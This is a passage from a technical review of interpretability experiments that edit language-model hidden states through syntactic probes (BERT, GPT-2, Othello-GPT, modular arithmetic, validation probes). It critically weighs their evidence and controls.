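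They also tried inserting the correct parse on 486 prompts from HANS, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" followed by "The actor danced". The NLI model always answered that the second sentence follows and was right half the time. NLI-HANS was right 99% of the time. Inserting the correct parse changed neither score significantly. This is informative for the NLI model, which had many errors to correct, but not very informative for NLI-HANS, which had almost none. Inserting the wrong parse would have been a better test, since accuracy should fall if the model relies on the parse.

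The effects may also be weak because part of the input was left unedited. In both the question-answering and the inference models, the researchers edited only the states of the ambiguous sentence, not those of the question or second sentence. Attention may already have carried information about the original parse into those other states before the edited layer, and later layers could recover it from there.

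### Supplying the correct parse

Since the question-answering model's answers followed the edits, Tucker and colleagues asked whether the right edit could also correct its mistakes. They wrote 288 prompts in which the verb shows which noun the relative clause describes, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?" The answer is "the keys" because "were" is plural; with "was", it would be "the cabinet". The researchers generated the correct parse of each sentence from its template and used distance probes to edit the model's layer 4 states towards that parse.

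The edits raised the model's F1 score, which measures how well the words of its answer match those of the correct one, and probes with more dropout usually raised it further. The researchers plot these scores without printing the values. They do print the scores from a smaller validation set, with different words, on which they chose the layer. These are the F1 scores at layer 4, in percent:

| Dropout rate | Stopping loss 0.05 | Stopping loss 0.1 | Stopping loss 0.2 | Stopping loss 0.3 |
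|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| 0.1 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| 0.3 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 75.8 |

The best score with dropout is 2.4 points above the best without it. The paper gives no score for the unedited model on this set, so the table shows how the probes compare but not how much the edits helped. The share of answers that match exactly rises from 62.5% with the best ordinary probe at this layer to 65.6% with the best dropout probes. Almost all the printed shares are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the set has 64 prompts and that the difference is only two answers.

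Layer 4 may also slightly favour dropout probes. Probes with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all did best at that layer, while ordinary probes reached their best F1 score of 73.4 at layers 1, 4 and 5.

The bottom row shows a decline that also appeared in the main test, where the probes with the most dropout did worse at the lowest stopping losses. With a dropout rate of 0.3, lowering the stopping loss from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces the F1 score from 75.8 to 67.2, which is below every score for ordinary probes at this layer. This decline led Tucker and colleagues to suspect that hidden states become unrealistic at low stopping losses. Longer edits could produce such states, and in the linear example a dropout probe requires a longer edit to reach the same prediction. If that is the cause, the settings that bring a dropout probe's loss lowest are also the most likely to damage the hidden state.

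Like the LSTM repair, the edit requires knowing the correct structure in advance. Still, the gain shows that some of the model's mistakes came from a missing or weak representation of the attachment, and that the later layers could use a better one.

### How far the reversal goes

Tucker and colleagues present the 2022 result as contrary to the earlier finding, but the studies differ in more than dropout. The 2022 study used the smaller BERT instead of the larger one and raised the limit on probe training from 30 passes through the data to 100. It also changed the prompts and stopped edits at a fixed loss instead of running them until the loss no longer improved.

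The runs without dropout used the same model, prompts and training limit as the dropout runs, so model size and longer training cannot explain the difference between dropout rates of 0 and 0.4. The masked-word results support this, because ordinary depth probes still had little or no effect in a smaller BERT after longer training. Edit length remains a possible confounder, since dropout probably makes the edits longer and Tucker and colleagues do not report how far the states moved. Length alone would not push the answers in opposite directions for the two parses, as the dropout edits did, but it could enlarge an existing difference. Comparing edits of equal length would show how much of the increase comes from reaching more copies of the syntactic information.

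Longer training accounts for part of the change since 2021. Ordinary distance probes trained for up to 100 passes had a small effect on the question-answering model, and the effect was smaller when training stopped at 30. The 2021 probes may therefore have missed a small effect because their training was too short.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of BERT's size. Tucker and colleagues did not report dropout probes for the larger question-answering model, so the 2021 null result could still hold for it. The second study shows that a similar model does respond to its parse and that the earlier probes could have missed such a response. Testing this in the original model would require training dropout probes on its hidden states and repeating the edits on the 192 relative-clause and 144 telescope prompts.

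## Editing unfinished parses in GPT-2

The BERT edits aimed at complete parses, but when GPT-2 predicts a word, the parse it might rely on is usually unfinished. For example, "Even though the band left the party" can be parsed in two ways. In the object parse, "the party" is the object of "left", and a clause with its own subject can follow, such as "we stayed". In the subject parse, "left" has no object, and "the party" is the subject of the next verb, as in "the party went on". BERT's garden-path sentences had the same ambiguity, but BERT's input also included the later verb.

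Eisape and colleagues first tried Hewitt and Manning's distance probe on GPT-2, and it worked almost as well as on BERT models of similar size. After the word "party", the recovered tree linked "party" to "left". After the next word, "went", the probe placed "party" closer to "went" than to "left", so the tree changed to make "party" the subject of "went", even though GPT-2 cannot revise the hidden states of earlier words.

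A distance probe still does not suit unfinished sentences. The tree it recovers always links every word, so it cannot show that "party" has no verb yet. The probe also recovers only one tree, whereas GPT-2 may give some probability to both parses.

### A parser that can wait

Eisape and colleagues therefore took their targets from a parser with a stack, an ordered list of words that are still waiting for a head. The stack starts with a marker called ROOT, and the parser has three actions:

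- GEN puts the next word on top of the stack.
- LEFT-ARC makes the second word from the top a dependent of the top word and removes the dependent.
- RIGHT-ARC makes the top word a dependent of the word below it and removes the dependent.

These actions parse "the dog bit the vet" as follows, leaving out the full stop. The top of the stack is on the right.

| Action | Result | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
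| GEN, GEN | Adds "the" and "dog" | ROOT, the, dog |
| LEFT-ARC | "the" depends on "dog" | ROOT, dog |
| GEN | Adds "bit" | ROOT, dog, bit |
| LEFT-ARC | "dog" depends on "bit" | ROOT, bit |
| GEN, GEN | Adds "the" and "vet" | ROOT, bit, the, vet |
| LEFT-ARC | "the" depends on "vet" | ROOT, bit, vet |
| RIGHT-ARC | "vet" depends on "bit" | ROOT, bit |
| RIGHT-ARC | "bit" depends on ROOT | ROOT |

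After "Even though the band left the party", the stack contains ROOT, "left" and "party", because all the other words have been attached to their heads. RIGHT-ARC would now make "party" the object of "left". GEN would keep "party" on the stack, where it could become the subject of a following "went". The two parses therefore differ in the next action, and a probe can assign a probability to each.

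### Three probes for the next action

Eisape and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on the Penn Treebank to predict these actions from GPT-2's hidden states. Each is based on a different hypothesis about how GPT-2 might encode an unfinished parse.

The geometric probe assumes that the parse lies in the distances and depths that structural probes measure. If $s_1$ is the top word on the stack and $s_2$ the word below it, the probability of moving on to the next word is

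$$P(\text{GEN}) = \sigma\left(\frac{d_B(h_{s_1},h_{s_2})-\tau}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $d_B$ is the predicted distance, $\sigma$ converts a number to a probability, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\beta$ sets how sharply the probability changes around it. With $\tau = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, a distance of 1 gives GEN a probability of 0.12, and a distance of 3 gives it 0.998. The remaining probability goes to the two arcs, and most of it should go to the arc that makes the deeper word the dependent. (The printed formulas have the two depths in the opposite order, which contradicts the explanation beside them.)

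The perceptron probe also uses the top two words on the stack but makes no assumption about geometry. It joins their hidden states into one vector and passes this through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that here has three layers:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\big(e_a^T\,\text{MLP}([h_{s_1},h_{s_2}]) + b_a\big)$$

The vector $e_a$ and the number $b_a$ are learned parameters for action $a$. The hypothesis is that the states of these two words contain, in some form, the information the parser needs to choose its next action.

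The third probe has no stack. A recurrent network summarises the actions so far, and the probe uses this summary to attend to the hidden states of all the words in the prefix. Eisape and colleagues trained the other two probes on both the smallest and the largest GPT-2, but they trained this one only on the smallest because they had limited computing resources.

When used as a parser, the perceptron probe attached more words to the correct head than either of the other two probes. The no-stack probe predicted individual actions best but built worse trees than the perceptron probe. Eisape and colleagues took this as a first sign that GPT-2's representation is stack-based but not necessarily geometric.

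### Editing before the next word

To test whether GPT-2's predictions depend on these structures, Eisape and colleagues moved the hidden states at one layer in small steps up the gradient of the probability that the probe gives to a chosen parse state $a$:

$$\hat{h} = h + \epsilon\,\nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}(a \mid h)$$

This is nearly the same as descending the usual probe loss, $L = -\log P_{\text{probe}}(a \mid h)$. By the chain rule,

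$$\nabla_h P_{\text{probe}} = -P_{\text{probe}}\,\nabla_h L$$

so the direction is identical but the step is shorter by a factor of $P_{\text{probe}}$. If the probe starts by giving the target a probability of 0.02, the first step is 50 times shorter than a step on the loss. Eisape and colleagues also describe the edit as propagating a loss, which would remove this factor, and they give neither the step size nor a stopping rule.

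For a single action, the perceptron probe's gradient is zero for every word except the top two on the stack. An edit at "party" therefore changes only the states of "left" and "party". The state of "party" matters most directly, because GPT-2 predicts the next word from the final-layer state of the last word. The edit comes before GPT-2 has processed any of the continuation, so no later word can encode the old parse, whereas in the question-answering BERT the unedited question may have encoded it.

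Eisape and colleagues trained separate probes for the edits, with a dropout rate of 0.4 on the hidden states, because the dropout improved the results, as it had in BERT. The parsing scores come from probes without this dropout, so they do not measure how well the probes used for the edits parse.

### Four continuations

The outcome measure is the change in surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability GPT-2 assigns to a continuation. Eisape and colleagues adapted an existing set of garden-path sentences and gave each prefix four continuations.

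| Continuation of "Even though the band left the party" | Parses it fits | Predicted effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| A clause with its own subject | Object parse | Higher after an edit towards the object parse |
| "went on." | Subject parse | Higher after an edit towards the subject parse |
| "that was raging" and the rest of a sentence | Both | Higher after either edit |
| A full stop | Neither | No change |

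The last two continuations are controls. An edit that damaged GPT-2's predictions in general, or favoured unrelated words, would probably change their probabilities too. The full stop is the clearer control, because the sentence cannot end there under either parse.

The prediction for "that was raging" is doubtful. If GPT-2 weighs two parses, the probability of a continuation $c$ is an average over them:

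$$P(c) = q\,P(c \mid \text{subject parse}) + (1-q)\,P(c \mid \text{object parse})$$

Here $q$ is the probability of the subject parse. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) uses a general form of this sum for models that build explicit parses. If an edit changes only $q$, and raising $q$ makes a continuation more probable, then lowering $q$ must make that continuation less probable.

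A second complication is that the parser's RIGHT-ARC action removes "party" from the stack, and a word that has left the stack can take no more dependents. To attach "that was raging" to "party", the parser must choose GEN first, even if "party" later turns out to be the object. If GPT-2 followed this parser exactly, an edit towards RIGHT-ARC should make "that was raging" less probable, although the phrase fits the object parse. Eisape and colleagues acknowledge that a parser with different actions might represent unfinished structure better.

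### What the edits changed

Of the three probes, only the perceptron probe produced edits that changed surprisal as predicted. In both sizes of GPT-2, and at several layers, its edits towards each parse had the expected effects on continuations that fit only one of the two parses.

The effect was most significant at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, but its size is unclear. Eisape and colleagues report that continuations with the subject parse became about eight times as probable on average, and give this as 3 nats. But 3 nats is a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. A factor of eight is 2.1 nats, or exactly 3 bits, so "nats" may be a mistake for "bits". If the average change were 3 nats, the average ratio would be at least 20, so averaging does not explain the mismatch. The published version repeats both figures.

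If the edit only changes the balance between two parses, it can multiply the probability of "went on" by at most $1/q$, where $q$ is the probability GPT-2 assigned to the subject parse before the edit. An eightfold rise therefore requires $q$ to be at most 12.5%, and a 20-fold rise requires it to be at most 5%. Either is possible for an unlikely parse, but a rise above $1/q$ would mean that the edit had changed more than the balance between the parses.

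Eisape and colleagues describe their effects as small in absolute terms. This is compatible with a large ratio, since a continuation that goes from 0.1% to 0.8% becomes eight times as likely but is still improbable. The ratio also comes from the most favourable layer.

The controls did not behave as predicted. According to the appendix, even the perceptron probe's edits had "less interpretable effects" on the continuations that fit both parses or neither. The failure for "that was raging" matters little, given the doubts about that prediction. The result for the full stop is more troubling, because no change of parse should affect it. However, surprisal magnifies small changes in the probability of unlikely words, so a rise from 0.01% to 0.08% lowers surprisal as much as a rise from 1% to 8%. A slight side effect of the edits could therefore have disturbed this control.

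General damage is still unlikely to explain the main result, because the edits towards the two parses had different effects in the expected directions. But the controls don't rule out that the edits changed more than the parse, and Eisape and colleagues report no random edits for comparison.

### Does GPT-2 keep a stack?

Eisape and colleagues conclude that language models learn stack-like representations of syntax and use them. They base this on the perceptron probe doing best across several tests, including the edits. But the geometric probe reads the same two words from the same stack, so its failure is not evidence for or against a stack. The failure suggests that a linear geometry was the wrong assumption, which is consistent with multi-layer distance probes working better in BERT.

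The comparison with the no-stack probe is more relevant, but the two probes differ in several ways. The no-stack probe receives the past actions and may predict much of the next action from them. The more it relies on them, the less its output depends on the hidden states and the less its edits can achieve. Its edits might therefore fail whether or not GPT-2 has a stack.

The stack in the perceptron probe is also outside GPT-2. The parsing program maintains it and selects the two hidden states for the probe. The edit only requires GPT-2 to encode, in the states of "left" and "party", whether one is the object of the other. GPT-2 does not have to store the waiting words in order or remove them once they have a head. A stricter test would use prefixes with several waiting words and check whether an edit that attaches the top word makes GPT-2 favour continuations that suit the word beneath it.

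Other algorithms could produce sensitivity to unfinished structure. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) studies one candidate, the inside-outside algorithm, which computes with the probabilities of all possible parses under a grammar instead of following a sequence of parser actions. The edits in GPT-2 do not distinguish between these algorithms, but they support the narrower conclusion that the relation between verb and noun affects the next word through features that the perceptron probe can reach.

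### Later experiments on the same ambiguity

Newer causal studies support that narrower conclusion but do not confirm that models use a stack. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied how Pythia-70m, a small open model, continues prefixes like "After the politician signed the bill". A comma fits if "the bill" is the object of "signed", and "was" fits if it is the subject of the next clause. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affected the choice between these two continuations, and labelled each feature by the text that activated it.

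Some of the influential features were syntactic, including detectors for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Pythia-70m normally favoured the comma, but it favoured "was" when Hanna and Mueller turned the subject detectors up at "bill", turned the object detectors off, and moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" to "signed". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The same edit worked on a larger set of 7,952 sentences, and a similar one worked in Gemma-2-2b, a larger model from Google.

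Hanna and Mueller had selected the features by their effect on these continuations, so some effect was expected. The result is informative because the features worked in the direction their labels imply, and on thousands of sentences not used in the selection. But some of the influential features were not syntactic and responded only to particular words, such as "the".

Hanna and Mueller also trained Eisape and colleagues' perceptron probe on Pythia-70m, although they thought the model probably lacked the mechanism the probe is based on. The probe gave both parses a moderate probability at every layer but the last. In two of the upper layers, 35% to 45% of the features that mattered for the model's choice were also among the most important for the probe, compared with almost none expected by chance. An edit through the probe needs this kind of overlap, but Hanna and Mueller did not make such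 an edit.

The features that affect a model's next-word predictions may have little effect on its later answers to questions about the sentence. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma-2-2b questions about complete garden-path sentences. It answered 71% correctly for this type of ambiguity, but editing the syntactic features barely changed its accuracy.

In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) also used the smallest GPT-2, but they tested the link between a verb and its subject, in sentences like "The flower by the bed is blooming". They took four attention heads that usually link a verb to its subject and forced them to attend only to the wrong noun. On a scale from 0 (GPT-2 treats the wrong noun as the subject) to 1 (it treats the real subject as the subject), the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. One explanation they offer is that other parts of the network also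 carry the subject's identity, a redundancy like the one Tucker and colleagues found in BERT.

Ding (2026) tested the largest models in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, measuring how a garden-path sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" affects the parse of the next sentence. In 22 models, the garden-path sentence made "the baby" more likely to be parsed as the object in "While the nurse washed the baby", even though "ran" had ruled out the object parse of "the deer". On average, the effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which "the deer" was the object.

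To locate the cause, Ding replaced the hidden states of "the deer" with states from a version of the sentence with a comma after "hunted", which makes "the deer" a subject from the start. Across nine models, 37% of the effect remained after this replacement. In Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, about 1% remained, with a margin of error reaching about 22%. Replacing the states only in the upper half of the network changed nothing in two of the three models tested. This is consistent with the strong result at layer 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers.

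Edits along a single probe direction were much less successful. A linear probe separated objects from subjects with 96% to 99% accuracy in all seven models that Ding tested this way. But moving the states of "the deer" towards "subject" along that direction removed more of the effect than moving them along random directions in only three of the seven. The random edits removed 17% to 58% of the effect, so without this comparison the probe edits would have looked successful in every model. Ding concludes that the object parse is spread over more than one direction. This does not contradict the GPT-2 result, because the experiment did not use a multi-layer probe with dropout, which might reach more of those directions.

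## Tests on models trained on Othello and arithmetic

After an edit towards the subject parse, GPT-2 should give "went on" a higher probability, but no rule determines how high. Experimenters can check only the direction of the change, so it is hard to tell whether the edit changed the parse or damaged the hidden states. Board games and arithmetic avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the rules and can compute the correct output for any edited state. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, similarly counts an edit as successful if it has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable in a known causal model.

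### A model of Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which hold discs from the start. A move is legal only if it encloses a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares far from the new disc.

Li and colleagues' model has eight layers, 512 numbers in each hidden state and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million parameters. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares. The input did not include the rules or the colours of the discs. After training, the model's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of test positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. Memorised games do not explain this low error rate, because it was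 still only 0.02% for a model whose training data excluded all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, while two-layer probes misclassified as little as 1.7%. On hidden states from an untrained model, two-layer probes misclassified more than 25% of squares, almost as many as linear probes. It is therefore unlikely that the two-layer probes computed the board state themselves.

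### Changing one square

Each edit was meant to represent a board that differed from the real one in a single square. For example, suppose black is to move and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because the move would enclose the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, this row no longer makes the move legal.

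The researchers computed the probe loss for the chosen square only. They got the best results by editing the latest move's hidden state at every layer from the fourth to the eighth, which stopped later layers from restoring the old board state. In one example, they changed a disc's colour at layer 5, but the probe at layer 6 detected the old colour again. The new colour persisted when they repeated the edit at later layers. Edits that began at lower layers disturbed layers that did not yet represent the board reliably, and edits that began near the top left too few layers for the model to compute new moves.

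To score an edit, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of the model's top predictions, and added up the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. They tested 1,000 boards reachable through legal play and 1,000 unreachable ones. Without an edit, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

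Every illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts twice. An average of 0.12 means 60 mistaken moves in 1,000 cases, so the model made no mistakes on at least 94% of the reachable boards and at least 97% of the unreachable ones. It cannot have learned the legal moves for the unreachable boards from games that led to them.

This score also penalizes edits that merely damage the model's predictions. An edit changed the set of legal moves by only about two squares on average, so to score well the model had to keep most of its old predictions and replace the right few. A random edit is very unlikely to cause that, so the lack of a random-edit control matters less here than in the language experiments.

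The loss did not prevent an edit from changing other squares. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for such changes at nine strengths. Only one strength lowered the average number of errors, from 0.22 to 0.19, and the others raised it, to as much as 0.77, so side effects on other squares were apparently not the main source of the remaining errors.

### Why a linear probe was enough

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda traced the failure of linear probes to their labels, which recorded each disc's colour. The failure had seemed to show that the model represents the board non-linearly. The model predicts moves for both players under the same rules, and its hidden states encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This changes every turn, even if the disc's colour does not.

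Let $r$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $m$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour $c$, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = r\,m = \mathrm{ReLU}(r+m) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-r-m) - 1$$

No weighted sum of $r$ and $m$ equals this product, but a two-layer probe can compute it with just two ReLU units. Nanda suspects that the original probe learned something similar.

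In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) systematically tested the new labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". A linear probe using these labels was right on 99.6% of squares. With the black and white labels, the best linear probe was right on 75.0% and the best two-layer probe on 98.7%.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared these probes with a classifier that had no access to the hidden states. It based its predictions on who had placed each disc and when, without accounting for later colour changes. This classifier was right about 80% of the time, so the 74.5% that Garg measured for a linear black-and-white probe is no evidence that the model tracks those changes. The linear probe with relative labels scored 98.6%.

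Relative labels also simplified the edit. At each layer, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's vector for the desired label:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

For a linear probe with two labels, gradient descent also moves the hidden state along a single line, so this is close to a gradient edit whose length the experimenter sets. The table gives the average number of errors, scored as before.

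| Change to the square | No edit | Gradient edit, two-layer probe | Added vector, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The probe thus needed two layers because its labels were "black" and "white", not because the model's own representation is non-linear. The deeper distance probes that worked best in BERT may have needed their extra layers for a similar reason. BERT could represent syntax linearly in some form other than distances in a dependency tree, and a deeper probe could be translating that form into distances.

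Such a translation can have side effects. In the formula for $c$, the gradient is the same for $r$ and $m$, so an edit meant to recolour one disc would also shift the information about whose turn it is. The low error counts suggest that this did little harm in Othello. But Nanda was wary of gradient edits through complex probes, because they can easily push a model far from how it normally functions.

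The successful edits do not show that the model relies only on its representation of the board. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most squares are full at that stage and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so simpler cues may be enough. But edits in this part of the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board representation still mattered.

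An edit can also succeed even if the probe does not find the exact direction the model uses. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which enclosed discs disappear. For this pair, the two games' probe vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet on the variant, edits with the ordinary game's probe worked nearly as well as those with the variant's own probe.

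### A failure in modular arithmetic

The arithmetic experiments gave the opposite result. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer GPT-2 to compute the remainder when $a^2 - b^2$ is divided by 113. The model answered every held-out problem correctly. Since $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, it could have computed either the two squares or the sum and the difference.

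The researchers compared counterfactual embeddings with causal abstraction analysis, the kind of test that Sutter and colleagues ran with non-linear maps. For this analysis, the researchers looked for a subspace of the hidden state that holds a variable and swapped in the variable's value from another input. The table shows their results with linear probes after the attention block.

| Variable | Probe accuracy | Edits that flipped the probe | Edits that gave the right new answer | Causal abstraction success |
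|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ | 100% | 100% | 1% | 98% |
| $-b^2$ | 100% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| $a+b$ | 0% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| $a-b$ | 0% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 3, the answer is 25 − 9 = 16. If an edit changes $a^2$ from 25 to 36, the answer should become 27. The edits always made the probe predict the new square, but the model gave the right new answer only about as often as random guessing among 113 numbers would. Two-layer probes did no better.

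Causal abstraction has an advantage because it is trained to produce the right new answers, but this alone cannot explain its success on the squares, since the same procedure failed on the sum and the difference. Two other tests gave the same result. Removing the weights that computed either square reduced the model's accuracy to about 1%, and further training on $a^2$ alone went faster than training a model from scratch. The model therefore used the squares, but the counterfactual embeddings did not detect this.

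In a second model, the edits mostly produced wrong answers. The model's input contained three numbers and a marker for one of two tasks, each of which required only two of the numbers. Two-layer probes could also read the irrelevant variable. Editing that variable should have left the answer unchanged, while editing a relevant one should have produced a specific new answer. Whichever variable the researchers edited, the model kept its old answer at most 2.5% of the time and gave the right new one at most 3.0% of the time. Causal abstraction succeeded in 93% to 94% of cases for the relevant variables.

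Lepori and colleagues concluded that the edited states acted as adversarial examples for the probe and destroyed the information the model needed. An experimenter who checked only whether the output changed would have concluded that the model used all three variables, including the irrelevant one.

The paper does not establish why the method failed here and succeeded in Othello. The location was not the problem, because causal abstraction worked after the same attention block. Nor can non-linear probes be the whole explanation, since edits through linear ones failed too. The edits may have been too large. Lepori and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 0.0001 for BERT in 2021, and report no distance limit. (The two rates are directly comparable only if both studies used the same optimiser.)

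The arithmetic task may also tolerate less error than Othello. An edit changes the probe's prediction as soon as the target has the highest score of 113 labels, but the rest of the model then has to do exact arithmetic with the edited vector. An Othello square has only three possible states. Lepori and colleagues did not try smaller edits or dropout probes, which might have worked better.

### From known rules to natural syntax

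The Othello experiment shows that gradient edits through a probe can change one part of a model's representation in a way that later layers can still use. This makes it more plausible that the edits in BERT and GPT-2 changed a parse. The arithmetic experiment shows that such edits can give a null result even when the model uses the variables, the probes are perfectly accurate, and the edits flip the probes' predictions every time.

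Neither result shows how often the method works on language. A small model with one task may store its variables more cleanly than a language model. Nanda points out that the Othello model probably has more parameters than its task requires, whereas language models always have too few for theirs. The board also largely determines which moves are legal, while syntax is only one of many influences on the next word. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) think it is possible to find a simple representation that fully determines the output of a model trained on an artificial task, but unlikely in ChatGPT.

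Lepori and colleagues saw some of this difference when they moved from arithmetic to subject-verb agreement. Their own method looks for the weights that compute a variable. In the smallest GPT-2, it found a set of weights whose removal made the model worse at agreement. In the next larger GPT-2, removing the weights it found in any one part of the network had little effect, possibly because several parts compute the subject's number redundantly. They did not test counterfactual embeddings on either model.

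Labels are also harder to choose for syntax than for Othello. In Othello, "mine" and "yours" are a simple alternative to "black" and "white", and researchers could easily confirm the right choice because they knew the rules perfectly. Linguists describe a sentence's structure in many ways, and a language model may use none of them exactly.

Subject-verb agreement comes closest to having a known correct output, since editing the state from "plural" to "singular" should change "are" to "is". But with only two verb forms to compare, a damaged state can produce the expected one half the time by chance. In the arithmetic task, it would produce the right answer less than 1% of the time.

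Artificial grammars are a middle ground between Othello and natural language. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) describes work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used probes to show that Transformers trained on such grammars build up parses from smaller pieces. Because the experimenter writes the grammar, they can calculate the exact probability of each next symbol under each parse. An edit from one parse to another could then be scored as strictly as a move in Othello.

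## Checking the edits with separate probes in BERT, Llama 3 and Pythia

In natural language, no rule gives the exact output that an edited state should produce, so researchers have looked for ways to check the edited state itself. The probe that guided the edit can't serve as this check, because gradient descent runs until that probe predicts the target label. In the modular arithmetic experiment, the edits changed the guiding probe's prediction every time but almost never produced the right new answer.

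Canby and colleagues therefore trained two more probes, called validation probes, which they did not use to make the edit. One predicts the property that the edit should change, and the other predicts a property that it should leave alone. They trained both only on the model's ordinary hidden states, because a probe trained on edited states could learn to recover the original label from traces of the edit, which the frozen model cannot learn to do.

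### The subject and the other noun

The sentences came from the Wikipedia corpus of Linzen and colleagues, with the verb left out. The edit was supposed to change the grammatical number of the subject while preserving that of the noun just before the verb, if that noun belonged to a prepositional phrase. In "The keys to the cabinet ____ on the table", an edit towards "singular" should change what the hidden state encodes about "keys" but not what it encodes about "cabinet". About 83% of the sentences had no such second noun.

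The researchers divided the sentences into three sets. They trained the guiding probe on the first and the validation probes on the second, and measured the edits on the third. If they had trained all the probes on the same sentences, a validation probe might have picked up the same accidental patterns as the guiding probe, and an edit that relied on those patterns might have passed the check.

The second set needed one more adjustment because the subject's number and the other noun's number are correlated in real text. In the test set, the subject was singular in about three quarters of the sentences with a singular second noun, but in only about half of those with a plural one. A probe trained on such sentences could use the subject's number as a clue to the other noun's. An edit that changed only the subject's number would then appear to have altered the other noun's as well. To prevent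 this, the researchers removed sentences from the second set until the two were roughly independent. The resulting probes identified the subject's number with 97.3% accuracy and the other noun's with 94.4%.

### Completeness and selectivity

Both scores use the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d_{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

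Completeness compares the validation probe's prediction after the edit, $p_c^{\text{after}}$, with the ideal prediction $e_{\text{target}}$, which gives the target label a probability of 1:

$$C = 1 - d_{TV}(p_c^{\text{after}}, e_{\text{target}})$$

With two labels, this is simply the probability that the validation probe gives to the target. Selectivity compares the other validation probe's predictions before and after the edit:

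$$S = 1 - \frac{d_{TV}(p_e^{\text{after}}, p_e^{\text{before}})}{1 - \min_i p_{e,i}^{\text{before}}}$$

The denominator is the largest shift that any edit could have caused from that starting point, so selectivity runs from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

For example, suppose the target for the sentence about the keys is "singular". After the edit, the first validation probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The second probe gives "cabinet" a 0.9 probability of being singular and 0.1 of being plural before the edit, and 0.6 and 0.4 after it. The distance between these two predictions is 0.3 and the largest possible distance is 0.9, so selectivity is $1 - 0.3/0.9 = 0.67$. Reliability is then $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.67 / 1.57$, or about 0.77.

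The harmonic mean prevents an edit from getting a high combined score by doing well on only one measure. An edit that does almost nothing might have a completeness of 0.02 and a selectivity of 1. The ordinary average of these is 0.51, but the harmonic mean is 0.04.

These scores can reveal an edit that changed only the guiding probe's prediction. Suppose a hidden state contains two copies of the subject's number and the guiding probe uses only one. A validation probe that uses both will detect the unedited copy, and completeness will fall. But if both probes use the same copy and the model uses the other, completeness will be high even though the model's output does not change. Completeness therefore measures what another probe can detect after the edit, which may differ from what the model uses. Selectivity covers only the property that the experimenter chose, so an edit could keep "cabinet"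 singular and still disturb the tense or meaning of the predicted verb.

### Gradient edits and AlterRep in BERT

Canby and colleagues edited the hidden state of the masked verb in the smaller, 12-layer BERT. For the gradient edits, they used probes with one to three hidden layers and the bounded rules FGSM and PGD. They also used AutoAttack, which combines several adversarial attacks. They compared these edits with AlterRep, a 2021 method by Ravfogel and colleagues that uses only linear probes.

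AlterRep starts by training a linear probe for number, removing the probe's direction from the hidden states, and training another probe on what remains. Repeating this gives a series of directions $w_1, \dots, w_r$ that all carry information about number. If these have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, any hidden state splits into its components along them and a remainder $P_N h$, which AlterRep does not change. It then places every component on the side of the target label:

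$$h' = P_N h + \alpha\, s \sum_{j=1}^{r} |w_j \cdot h|\, w_j$$

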